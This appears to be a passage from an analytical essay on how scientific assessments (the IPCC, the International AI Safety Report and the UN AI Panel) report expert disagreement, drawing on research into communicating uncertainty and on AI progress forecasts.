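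The results also depend on choices analysts make after the experts have answered. Three percentiles don't determine the shape of a distribution, so analysts have to choose one. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* tried several shapes for the same expert answers and found that projections of Antarctica's contribution differed considerably, especially in the tails. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal had earlier proposed a different way of combining the answers from the 2012 elicitation, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied with further analysis. A combined distribution can look more objective than it is, because someone chose the experts, the seed questions, the cutoff and the shape.

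An assessment could publish each expert's answer next to the combined one. Other teams could then combine the answers by a different rule, and readers could check whether a moderate average hides two opposed camps. Bamber and colleagues posted the experts' responses online and listed the participants by name, but identified the scores only by number. Numbering the answers spares experts from having to defend an unpopular figure in public. It also makes it harder to ask the outliers for their reasons, so a short written explanation with each answer would help.

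IPCC authors would normally have to rely on elicitations that other scientists have published, as they did in AR6. A chapter team could poll its own members much more easily, but those members would be judging questions they had already discussed for years. In planning AR7, governments agreed to go ahead with an expert workshop on methods of assessment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. They put off deciding whether to hold a meeting on high-impact events and tipping points, where experts' estimates probably differ most.

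## Does publishing disagreement weaken trust or delay action?

An assessment that printed each expert's probability might lose its readers' trust or give governments an excuse to wait. Many scientists fear this, which is one reason they try to speak with one voice. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on the question, and the results depend on the kind of uncertainty people read about:

- A numerical range: the sea will rise by 0.5 to 2 m.
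- Admitted ignorance: nobody can yet predict how fast the ice will flow.
- Expert conflict: one glaciologist expects 0.5 m and another expects 2 m.

The same evidence can often appear in more than one form. Benjamin and Budescu (2018) used this in their experiments for *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showing people sets of sea-level projections that were precise but conflicting, imprecise but in agreement, or both conflicting and imprecise.

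### Ranges and admitted ignorance

Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) gave a representative sample of 1,174 Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Some read only the most likely figure, some also read a worst case, and others read both a best and a worst case. Giving both cases raised trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, but adding only the worst case did not. According to Stanford University (2019), half the respondents also read that "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the study, explains that this sentence undermined the benefit of giving both cases.

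Howe suggested that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors nobody can quantify. For AR4's sea-level range, that would have meant playing down the caveat about ice flow, the most important thing for a coastal planner to know. AR6's low-confidence range may be a better solution because it puts upper and lower figures on the poorly understood processes.

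*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on 5,780 people that compared ranges with vaguer wording. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some also saw a range, and others were told that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

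Researchers usually report such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the higher-scoring group would have the higher score about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2, and 64% of the time when it is 0.5. Pooling their four online experiments, van der Bles and her co-authors got these effects:

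| What people read besides the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence stating that the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, run on the BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the number or in the statisticians.

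That range was narrow, whereas ranges for sea level can span more than a metre. In one of the online experiments, doubling the width of a range made little difference, perhaps because people had nothing to compare it with. But *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of research on health advice, notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They conclude that expressing uncertainty as ranges or probabilities had either positive effects or none. Their table lists one exception, a 1995 paper in which such figures raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. Admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed results. Six publications found positive effects and seven found negative effects,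 with one publication counted in both groups. In one of the six, people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limitations.

### Experts who contradict each other

Expert conflict had the worst results in Gustafson and Rice's review. They list 17 publications in which it had negative effects and conclude that it never had positive ones.

However, their table shows that in seven of the 17 the only negative effect was that people felt less certain or thought scientists were. If scientists really do disagree, readers who conclude that scientists are less certain have understood the message. This would be a problem only if they overreacted, for example by taking a dispute about ice sheets as a reason to doubt that people are warming the planet.

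*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports two survey experiments with 3,331 people. The experiments varied the share of experts who agreed about environmental policy, using figures such as 60%, 80% and 98%. The paper concludes that even modest dissent undermines public support. But according to Gustafson and Rice, more agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among those who didn't, possibly because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion. Emphasizing unanimity in an assessment may therefore put off the people who most need persuading.

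In *Support for climate policy and societal action*, Ding, Maibach and colleagues found a similar link in a survey. People who thought scientists disagreed about global warming were less certain that it was happening and less supportive of climate policy. But a survey can't show that perceived disagreement lowered their support, since people who already oppose climate policy may prefer to believe that scientists disagree.

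*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared how 2,247 Americans responded to several kinds of uncertainty. One version of a news article said that some scientists disagreed, and another said that much remained unknown. Only disagreement had a significant negative effect, and only in articles on climate change, not in those on labelling genetically modified food or on hazards from machinery.

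In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants and found only small effects for every kind of uncertainty. The table gives the effect size (*d*) for each outcome.

| Kind of uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted ignorance | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
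| Ranges and other technical uncertainty | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 (three studies) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Expert conflict | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.12 (not significant) |

A *d* of −0.12 means that about 53% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had not read about the conflict would have a more favourable attitude than one who had, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect on intentions is the same size and just misses statistical significance, so these studies don't rule out a slight delay in action.

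Readers in some countries may react more strongly. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered credibility by 0.15 in countries where people tolerate ambiguity least, such as South Korea, and had no effect elsewhere. But most of the samples from the less tolerant countries came from a single experiment that Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues ran during the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021).

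In another synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked only at trust in the source. They pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies showed none. Opposite reactions can average to zero, however. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) had expected uncertainty to reduce trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supported. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such difference when they tested migration statistics on supporters and opponents of immigration.

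How experts express a disagreement may matter as much as whether they disagree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which half the experts claimed that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. People found them less credible than experts who all agreed that the link was uncertain. An assessment's authors could apply this by jointly stating that the evidence supports two positions and explaining both, rather than presenting two camps attacking each other.

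Most of these experiments also tested dissent that made the main claim less believable, whereas the IPCC's critics often want it to publish dissent from experts who think the danger is greater than the report suggests. Two glaciologists who expect the ice to collapse faster give readers no reason to doubt that the sea is rising, and might make them more worried. The closest test is a Canadian study, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, in which participants were told that experts disagreed about a microorganism in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the microorganism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

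### What a statement of consensus achieves

Experiments that tell people scientists agree give indirect evidence about the effects of disagreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024; 10,527 participants) found that telling people scientists agree that climate change is real and human-caused substantially corrected misperceptions of the consensus (*d* = 0.47), but only slightly increased belief in climate change itself. Pooled results from 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination were similar, with effects of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief.

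People therefore learn from a message about consensus mainly that the consensus exists. An assessment that looked somewhat less unanimous would probably reduce public belief only slightly, provided it kept its agreed statements on the main points. AR6 could report that humans have "unequivocally" warmed the climate and still show that experts disagree about Antarctica. Few experiments have tested this combination. The nearest may be a small experiment on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, in which a hedged statement, accompanied by information on where most of the evidence lay, made students think scientists were more certain and less divided.

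Opponents can still exploit a published disagreement. In a 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans, politicisation weakened the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans. Warning people beforehand about misleading claims is a partial remedy. In two later climate experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review, with 714 and 2,167 participants, reports of expert conflict made people think scientists were less certain, but such a warning could remove that effect. An assessment could likewise state next to a dissenting view which findings the dissenters accept, which would make it harder for people who manufacture doubt to quote them as rejecting everything.

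### What officials make of words and ranges

Nearly all this research tests members of the public, who read a short text and answer questions in the same sitting. An assessment's first readers are officials, who have advisers, more time and often a national interest to defend. The studies are also hard to compare because they measure uncertainty in different ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures in 58 studies.

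The best-known research on the IPCC's wording concerns its probability terms. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from AR4 and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, even when people had the definitions in front of them. A follow-up published in 2014 found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Writing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions.

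Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 75% will underrate a well-supported finding, and someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% will overrate a remote danger. So readers may come away with different probabilities even if governments and authors agree on every word of an SPM.

In a 2017 study, Valentina Bosetti, Elke Weber, Budescu and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference to estimate warming by 2100, before and after seeing a summary of climate models' forecasts. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs. They moved further towards the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. The format made no difference to business students who took the same test, so officials may not react like the public.

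The study supports showing the spread behind a range, at least for models. Estimates from named experts might work differently, because a delegate can attack a person's judgement or motives more easily than a model run.

Labeling evidence as weak has a clearer downside. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, a study of public health information, found that people who saw that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and relied on it less in their decisions. Explaining the label did not change this. Relying less on weak evidence is often sensible, but a coastal planner who ignored AR6's low-confidence range because of its label would leave out the outcomes that could do the most damage.

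The effect of publishing uncertainty also depends on whether it concerns the danger or the remedy. In trials in Norway and the United States, reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, telling people how uncertain researchers were that wearing glasses protects against COVID-19 made them less willing to wear glasses in a future surge. People have less reason to take a precaution that may not work. Uncertainty about the danger can instead be a reason to take more precaution, such as building a higher sea wall when it is unclear how high the sea will rise.

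None of these experiments can show whether published dissent would delay government action. Governments that want to delay can already quote the IPCC's caveats, and a footnote recording dissent may not deter governments that want to act.

### When a confident statement turns out wrong

Hiding uncertainty may lead to a greater loss of trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes the best evidence for this, an experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine turned out to be less effective than first announced, trust fell less among people whose initial announcement had included the uncertainty. The experiment directly tested what happens when a confident figure proves wrong, but it concerned a new vaccine, not an assessment that readers have known for decades.

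Van der Bles made a similar argument in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, warning that people may react badly if they later feel misled by estimates presented as certain. That is plausible, but it was her opinion, and her experiments did not test it. Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic is also inconclusive. Guo and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures in which trust in scientists fell from 39% to 23%, and attribute the fall to the uncertainties scientists faced. But scientists and officials also made some confident statements that they later revised, and the figures can't separate the two causes.

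There is even less evidence on the effects of revealing hidden disagreement. The reaction in 2009 to Phil Jones's email about keeping two papers out of AR4 shows how damaging a disclosure can look, but other leaked emails and the error about Himalayan glaciers came to light within months of it, so its effect on trust is hard to separate from theirs. An experiment could isolate the effect of a disclosure by telling all participants that a panel agreed on a forecast and later telling half of them that two members had objected.

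## How do the international assessments of AI handle disagreement?

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments: the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Neither asks government delegates to approve its text, so if their reports understate disagreement, line-by-line approval can't be the cause. The cause would have to be the experts themselves, whoever has the final say, or the way governments choose the members.

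### A chair with the last word

The International AI Safety Report goes back to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations backed a shared assessment of the most advanced AI systems. The UK government commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates appeared between the full reports. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities in October 2025, and another update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards that November.

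The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for handling disputes, which date from February 2024. The Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Some nominees are officials and others are academics. Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, and Brazil chose a university professor, according to the member list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

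If the advisers disagree about the content, the rules provide for these steps:

1. The Chair and the secretariat, which the UK government hosts, try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus.
2. If the advisers still can't agree after meeting, the Chair decides.
3. The advisers receive a near-final version. Any who still disagree may have their views noted in the report, in a footnote or an appendix.

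No adviser can block a sentence under these rules, whereas in Berlin objections from some governments were enough to remove whole passages from the IPCC's summary. Bengio could keep such passages and note the objections, so a great deal depends on his judgement.

Only the governments' nominees can record dissent, not the scientists who write the report. A nominee could give reasons and an alternative conclusion, which would come close to a minority report, but the rules require neither. The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts, but these rules don't require the Chair to do so.

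It is unclear whether anyone has used the option. The contents list of the 2026 edition has no appendix of differing views, though a differing view could appear in a footnote. The option may not have applied to that edition, because the 2024 rules cover only the interim and first full reports and call for a review before any later one. However, the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still mentioned the option in July 2025, when officials updated the list of advisers.

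Government nominees and companies commented on the draft of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report's page states that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". It also states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", which is true only if "influence" means control.

### Disagreement in the 2026 edition

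The rules require the report to state where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does this most fully on how capable AI will be by 2030. According to the report, progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". It also includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

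| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Larger training runs bring little improvement, or investment drops |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but can't reliably learn new skills | Current methods improve only gradually, and data, energy and hardware run short |
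| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome today's weaknesses |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | Major new methods appear, and AI itself contributes more and more to AI development |

A government official who reads only the edition's executive summary will therefore learn that progress might stop or might speed up sharply. But the scenarios come without probabilities, so the official can't tell whether experts consider a stall about as likely as an acceleration or ten times less likely. The official would presumably prepare differently in each case.

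Bengio and colleagues give probabilities for one possible route to acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, two years of progress would match the progress from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month.

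These figures are more informative than a statement that experts disagree, because they show what each group expects. But each figure is a median, so it leaves out the spread within the group.

Elsewhere the edition mostly describes disagreements in words. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Some researchers expect shortages of data and energy to hold AI back, and others expect AI's contribution to research to overcome such limits. The edition gives the arguments on both sides but not how many experts hold each view, since "some" could mean three people or most of the field. Adopting the International Agency for Research on Cancer's practice of indicating how much support each interpretation had would provide this information.

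The treatment of disagreement also varies by subject. In the executive summary, the paragraph on jobs reports that economists disagree. Another paragraph covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It states that current systems can't yet do this but are improving in relevant ways. It gives no range of expert views on how likely loss of control is, though this is one of the most disputed questions about AI.

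Readers also can't see how the contributors disagree. The introduction acknowledges that they "differ on some points" but doesn't list them. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists whose public views on the dangers of AI are far apart, but the report doesn't attribute positions to either. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, the Chair or any government that supported it. The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". Its listed members include nominees from China, India and Saudi Arabia, but none from the United States.

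### Forty experts and a disclaimer

The UN AI Panel has to reach agreement among many more members of equal standing. The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325 in August 2025, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts to three-year terms from a list the Secretary-General proposed. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

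The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements" without prescribing policy. Military uses of AI are outside its remit. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Governments discuss what to do about the findings in a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

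Bengio explained this division between science and policy when he and Ressa presented the panel's first report on 1 July 2026. He said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the UN to keep science and policy apart. Governments can still influence the panel by choosing its members, but they don't review its text line by line.

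The UN panel's experts first met in March. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and wrote the report in what Ressa called "about a month and a half". Outside experts normally get longer than that to review the first draft of an IPCC report. The panel called its report preliminary and planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

The report carries a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus", that no member is expected to endorse every point, and that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". *Governing AI for Humanity*, an earlier report by a different group, the UN AI Advisory Body, has nearly the same sentences but claims a "majority consensus". Neither text states how many members disagreed or about what. The disclaimer lets members sign without accepting every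 point, much as the philosophers Beatty and Moore recommend, but they also wanted the public to know which position had met opposition.

According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript of the briefing, Ressa told reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". When 40 scientists from different contexts have to agree, she said, "You build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

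This is almost exactly what critics of the IPCC suspect happens in author teams, and here a co-chair volunteered it. But Ressa treated two different outcomes as one. Suppose five members put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The central estimate is 10%, but the highest minimum that all five accept is "at least 1%". A report that gives the minimum is biased towards caution, while one that gives the central estimate isn't, though it may hide the 60%.

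Her account also fits poorly with the disclaimer. If the report contained only what all 40 accepted, it would not need to warn that some members might not endorse every point. She may have been describing the main warnings, which everyone supported, while the disclaimer covers the details. She was also introducing the report to journalists and had a reason to stress that even its cautious version was alarming. Her statement is good evidence of how one co-chair saw the negotiations, but only the drafts could show whether stronger claims were toned down.

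### Where the UN report shows disagreement

The July report is most open about disagreement in its section on economics, where it notes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". It gives the following estimates:

| Estimate | Projected effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Less than 1% added to productivity over ten years |
| Intermediate | Gross domestic product 5–7% higher over ten years |
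| Full automation | Output roughly ten times higher, with sharply lower real wages |
| Median of a large expert survey | About 1.2% a year added to US productivity by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly |

"Productivity" here means total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The list shows the range of estimates, but the figures measure different things. An extra 1.2% a year would add up to about 13% over a decade, far more than the conservative estimate. But a footnote describes the 1.2% as overall productivity growth, not AI's contribution to it. If the footnote is right, the survey may be much closer to the conservative forecast than it looks.

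The footnote also reports that most of the disagreement among the experts in that survey remained when they all assumed the same rate of AI progress. In an invented example, a group of economists forecasts growth of 0.5 to 2% if they assume slow progress and 1 to 3% if they assume rapid progress. Learning how fast AI will advance would leave most of their dispute unsettled, because they disagree mainly about how the economy will respond.

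Bengio gave reporters a different explanation at the launch, saying that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of where AI is heading. The survey is better evidence on this point than his impression. The difference matters to a government deciding what to study, since Bengio's explanation suggests a need for better forecasts of AI, while the other suggests a need for better research on labour markets.

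Elsewhere, the report presents a disputed claim as a finding. Its overview refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but according to a box 15 pages later, some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while others contest this. In one of these cases, which led Romania's Constitutional Court to annul a presidential election, the role of social media algorithms is one of several disputed factors. The box also cites experiments in which an AI model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, but these laboratory results don't show that such a model decided an election. As with AR4's sea-level range, a reader who sees only the more prominent passage misses the caveat.

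The UN report's account of AI's future is also narrower than the Safety Report's. Bengio said at the launch that the UN report "really hammers" the uncertainty about how AI will develop, and he told reporters that companies' progress might stall as early as the next month. The report acknowledges possible shortages of energy and data. But it describes a single sequence, from early AI agents in the short term to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. Unlike the OECD, it includes no scenarios in which progress stalls or slows.

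A closing section lists seven areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up across the economy;
- how AI will affect the labour market;
- how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemistry and biology;
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals;
- the effects of the global supply chain behind AI;
- how well existing rules and other governance instruments work;
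- how individual use of AI adds up to effects on society.

This is a useful guide for people who fund research, but it doesn't distinguish questions that experts agree nobody can answer from questions on which they disagree. The section on jobs has a similar problem. It contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that national institutions influence the effect. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so some of the difference could come from which workers the studies measured.

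### The charge of smoothing

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel for not explaining how it dealt with disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had a mandate to document disagreements but had presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They consider disagreement normal among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions, and think the panel is valuable because it can make disputes visible.

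The passages on elections and on AI's future support the critics. The economics section counts against the broadest form of their charge, because it prints widely different forecasts and explains some of the reasons for the differences. The critics' complaint about procedure is harder to answer. The report describes how often the members met, but not what counted as consensus, how members settled disputes or what a member in the minority could do.

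Tucker and colleagues also object that the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and catastrophic risk, compared with the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they don't question those members' integrity. The report's contents only partly support the objection. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but at least five of the eight main findings concern unequal access, neglected languages, local conditions, the information environment or human rights. The critics have a stronger case when they ask how the panel ranked its topics, because the report describes them as "some of the most pressing ones" without explaining how the members chose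 them.

Ressa and the Umeå researchers suspect the report of erring in opposite directions. Both could be right, because a report can devote a lot of space to a danger and still describe it cautiously. IPCC authors have faced the same two complaints.

The critics' other concern is independence. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It also relies heavily on evidence from AI developers or people close to them, while warning that developers largely test their own systems. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's output as they do the IPCC's summaries. The report does state that the panel had full discretion over the content, and that the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on matters of substance. But the secretariat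 belongs to a UN office with its own policy responsibilities, and the critics want a firmer separation. Dignum also has a connection to the subject, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

At the launch, the co-chairs had already presented the report as a first step and defended its separation from policy as the way to protect the science. That separation addresses the concern about government interference better than the concern that disagreements get smoothed over, since experts can do that themselves without any government involved.

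### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteer scientists, whom the working group bureaus choose largely from nominations | More than 30 writers under a Chair, who appoints them | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints, with drafting support |
| Who approves | Governments approve the SPM line by line and accept the chapters | The Chair has the final say | The members, by "broad consensus" |
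| What happens to dissent | Governments can have it recorded; authors must describe valid views they can't reconcile | Under the 2024 rules, government nominees can have it noted | A general disclaimer; the July report describes no way to record an individual's view |
| How often it reports | Full assessments six to eight years apart, with special reports in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |

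Governments haven't endorsed the findings of either AI assessment the way they endorse an SPM, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can point out that it came from Bengio's team or from 40 individuals.

The two AI assessments are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The UN report cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is available. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence for a conclusion than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

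The AI bodies publish reports frequently, which gives them chances to correct themselves that the IPCC lacks. The UN panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

Even yearly reports can become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By July, the best score on the test's first three tiers had reached 88%, according to the UN panel. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, and one forecast is weak evidence about the others. But the experts' central estimate was much too low, and a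 search for consensus probably didn't cause the error, because the study was a survey of forecasts, not a negotiated text.

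## Which lessons from the IPCC hold for assessments of AI risk?

Critics and supporters alike have called the UN AI Panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The comparison works well for how people behave when they write a joint report. Forty AI experts who want wording they can all accept may drift towards the minimum they all agree on, as Ressa suggested the panel had done, and for the same reasons as an IPCC chapter team writing about ice sheets. The comparison works less well for the subject matter, because AI experts disagree about events that they define in different ways, and outsiders can check less of the evidence than they can in climate science.

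### How far the forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports when a panel of AI experts and superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

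The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread. Combining the two median answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065. The question also concerns what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's presentation of the panel, show that the Institute had to correct an earlier report because it had framed a similar question incorrectly.

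The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives much earlier dates for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, both about a year and a half earlier than their medians three months before. In its next update, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again and clarified that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

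Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, for instance if they thought other professions would be harder to automate than programming. But the two groups also disagree when they use the same measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. The median expert on the Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. In April, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder by mid-2028, and he thought it would need the same reliability on tasks that take a person a year.

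Suppose an assessment tried to cover experts' differing forecasts in one agreed sentence, such as "AI may be able to do most professional work within the coming decades." Experts who expect this in 2030 and experts who expect it in 2065 could both sign it. A government deciding what to teach people who will start work in 2032 would learn very little from it. It would be more useful for the experts to agree on the definition of the milestone and the assumptions behind each forecast. The report could then print the forecasts separately, much as AR6 gave contested ice-sheet processes their own range.

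### Do experts underestimate AI?

The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* makes a charge similar to the one against the IPCC. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

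A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The jump was therefore real but smaller than the percentages made it seem. Other results are consistent with the Institute's conclusion. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

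Like the IPCC's sea-level projections of 2001 and 2007, these estimates were too conservative. But the Institute reported the median of the panelists' individual forecasts, not a negotiated figure, so a search for consensus can't explain the error. An AI assessment that replaced negotiation with a poll might therefore underestimate progress just as much.

Some forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast progress.

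An expert can also underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate its danger. In an invented example, an expert gives a 10% chance that AI will acquire some dangerous ability by 2030, and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If better estimates would have been 60% and 0.5%, the risk is only 0.3%.

### The case that the risk is overstated

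Sceptics mostly dispute the second number in that calculation, the chance that a capable system would do catastrophic harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did, which gives people time to adapt. Benchmarks test whether a system can solve a well-defined problem, but a catastrophe would usually take many real-world steps, and the system could fail or people could intervene at each one. Sceptics can also point out that people who study AI risk often chose the subject because they were already worried.

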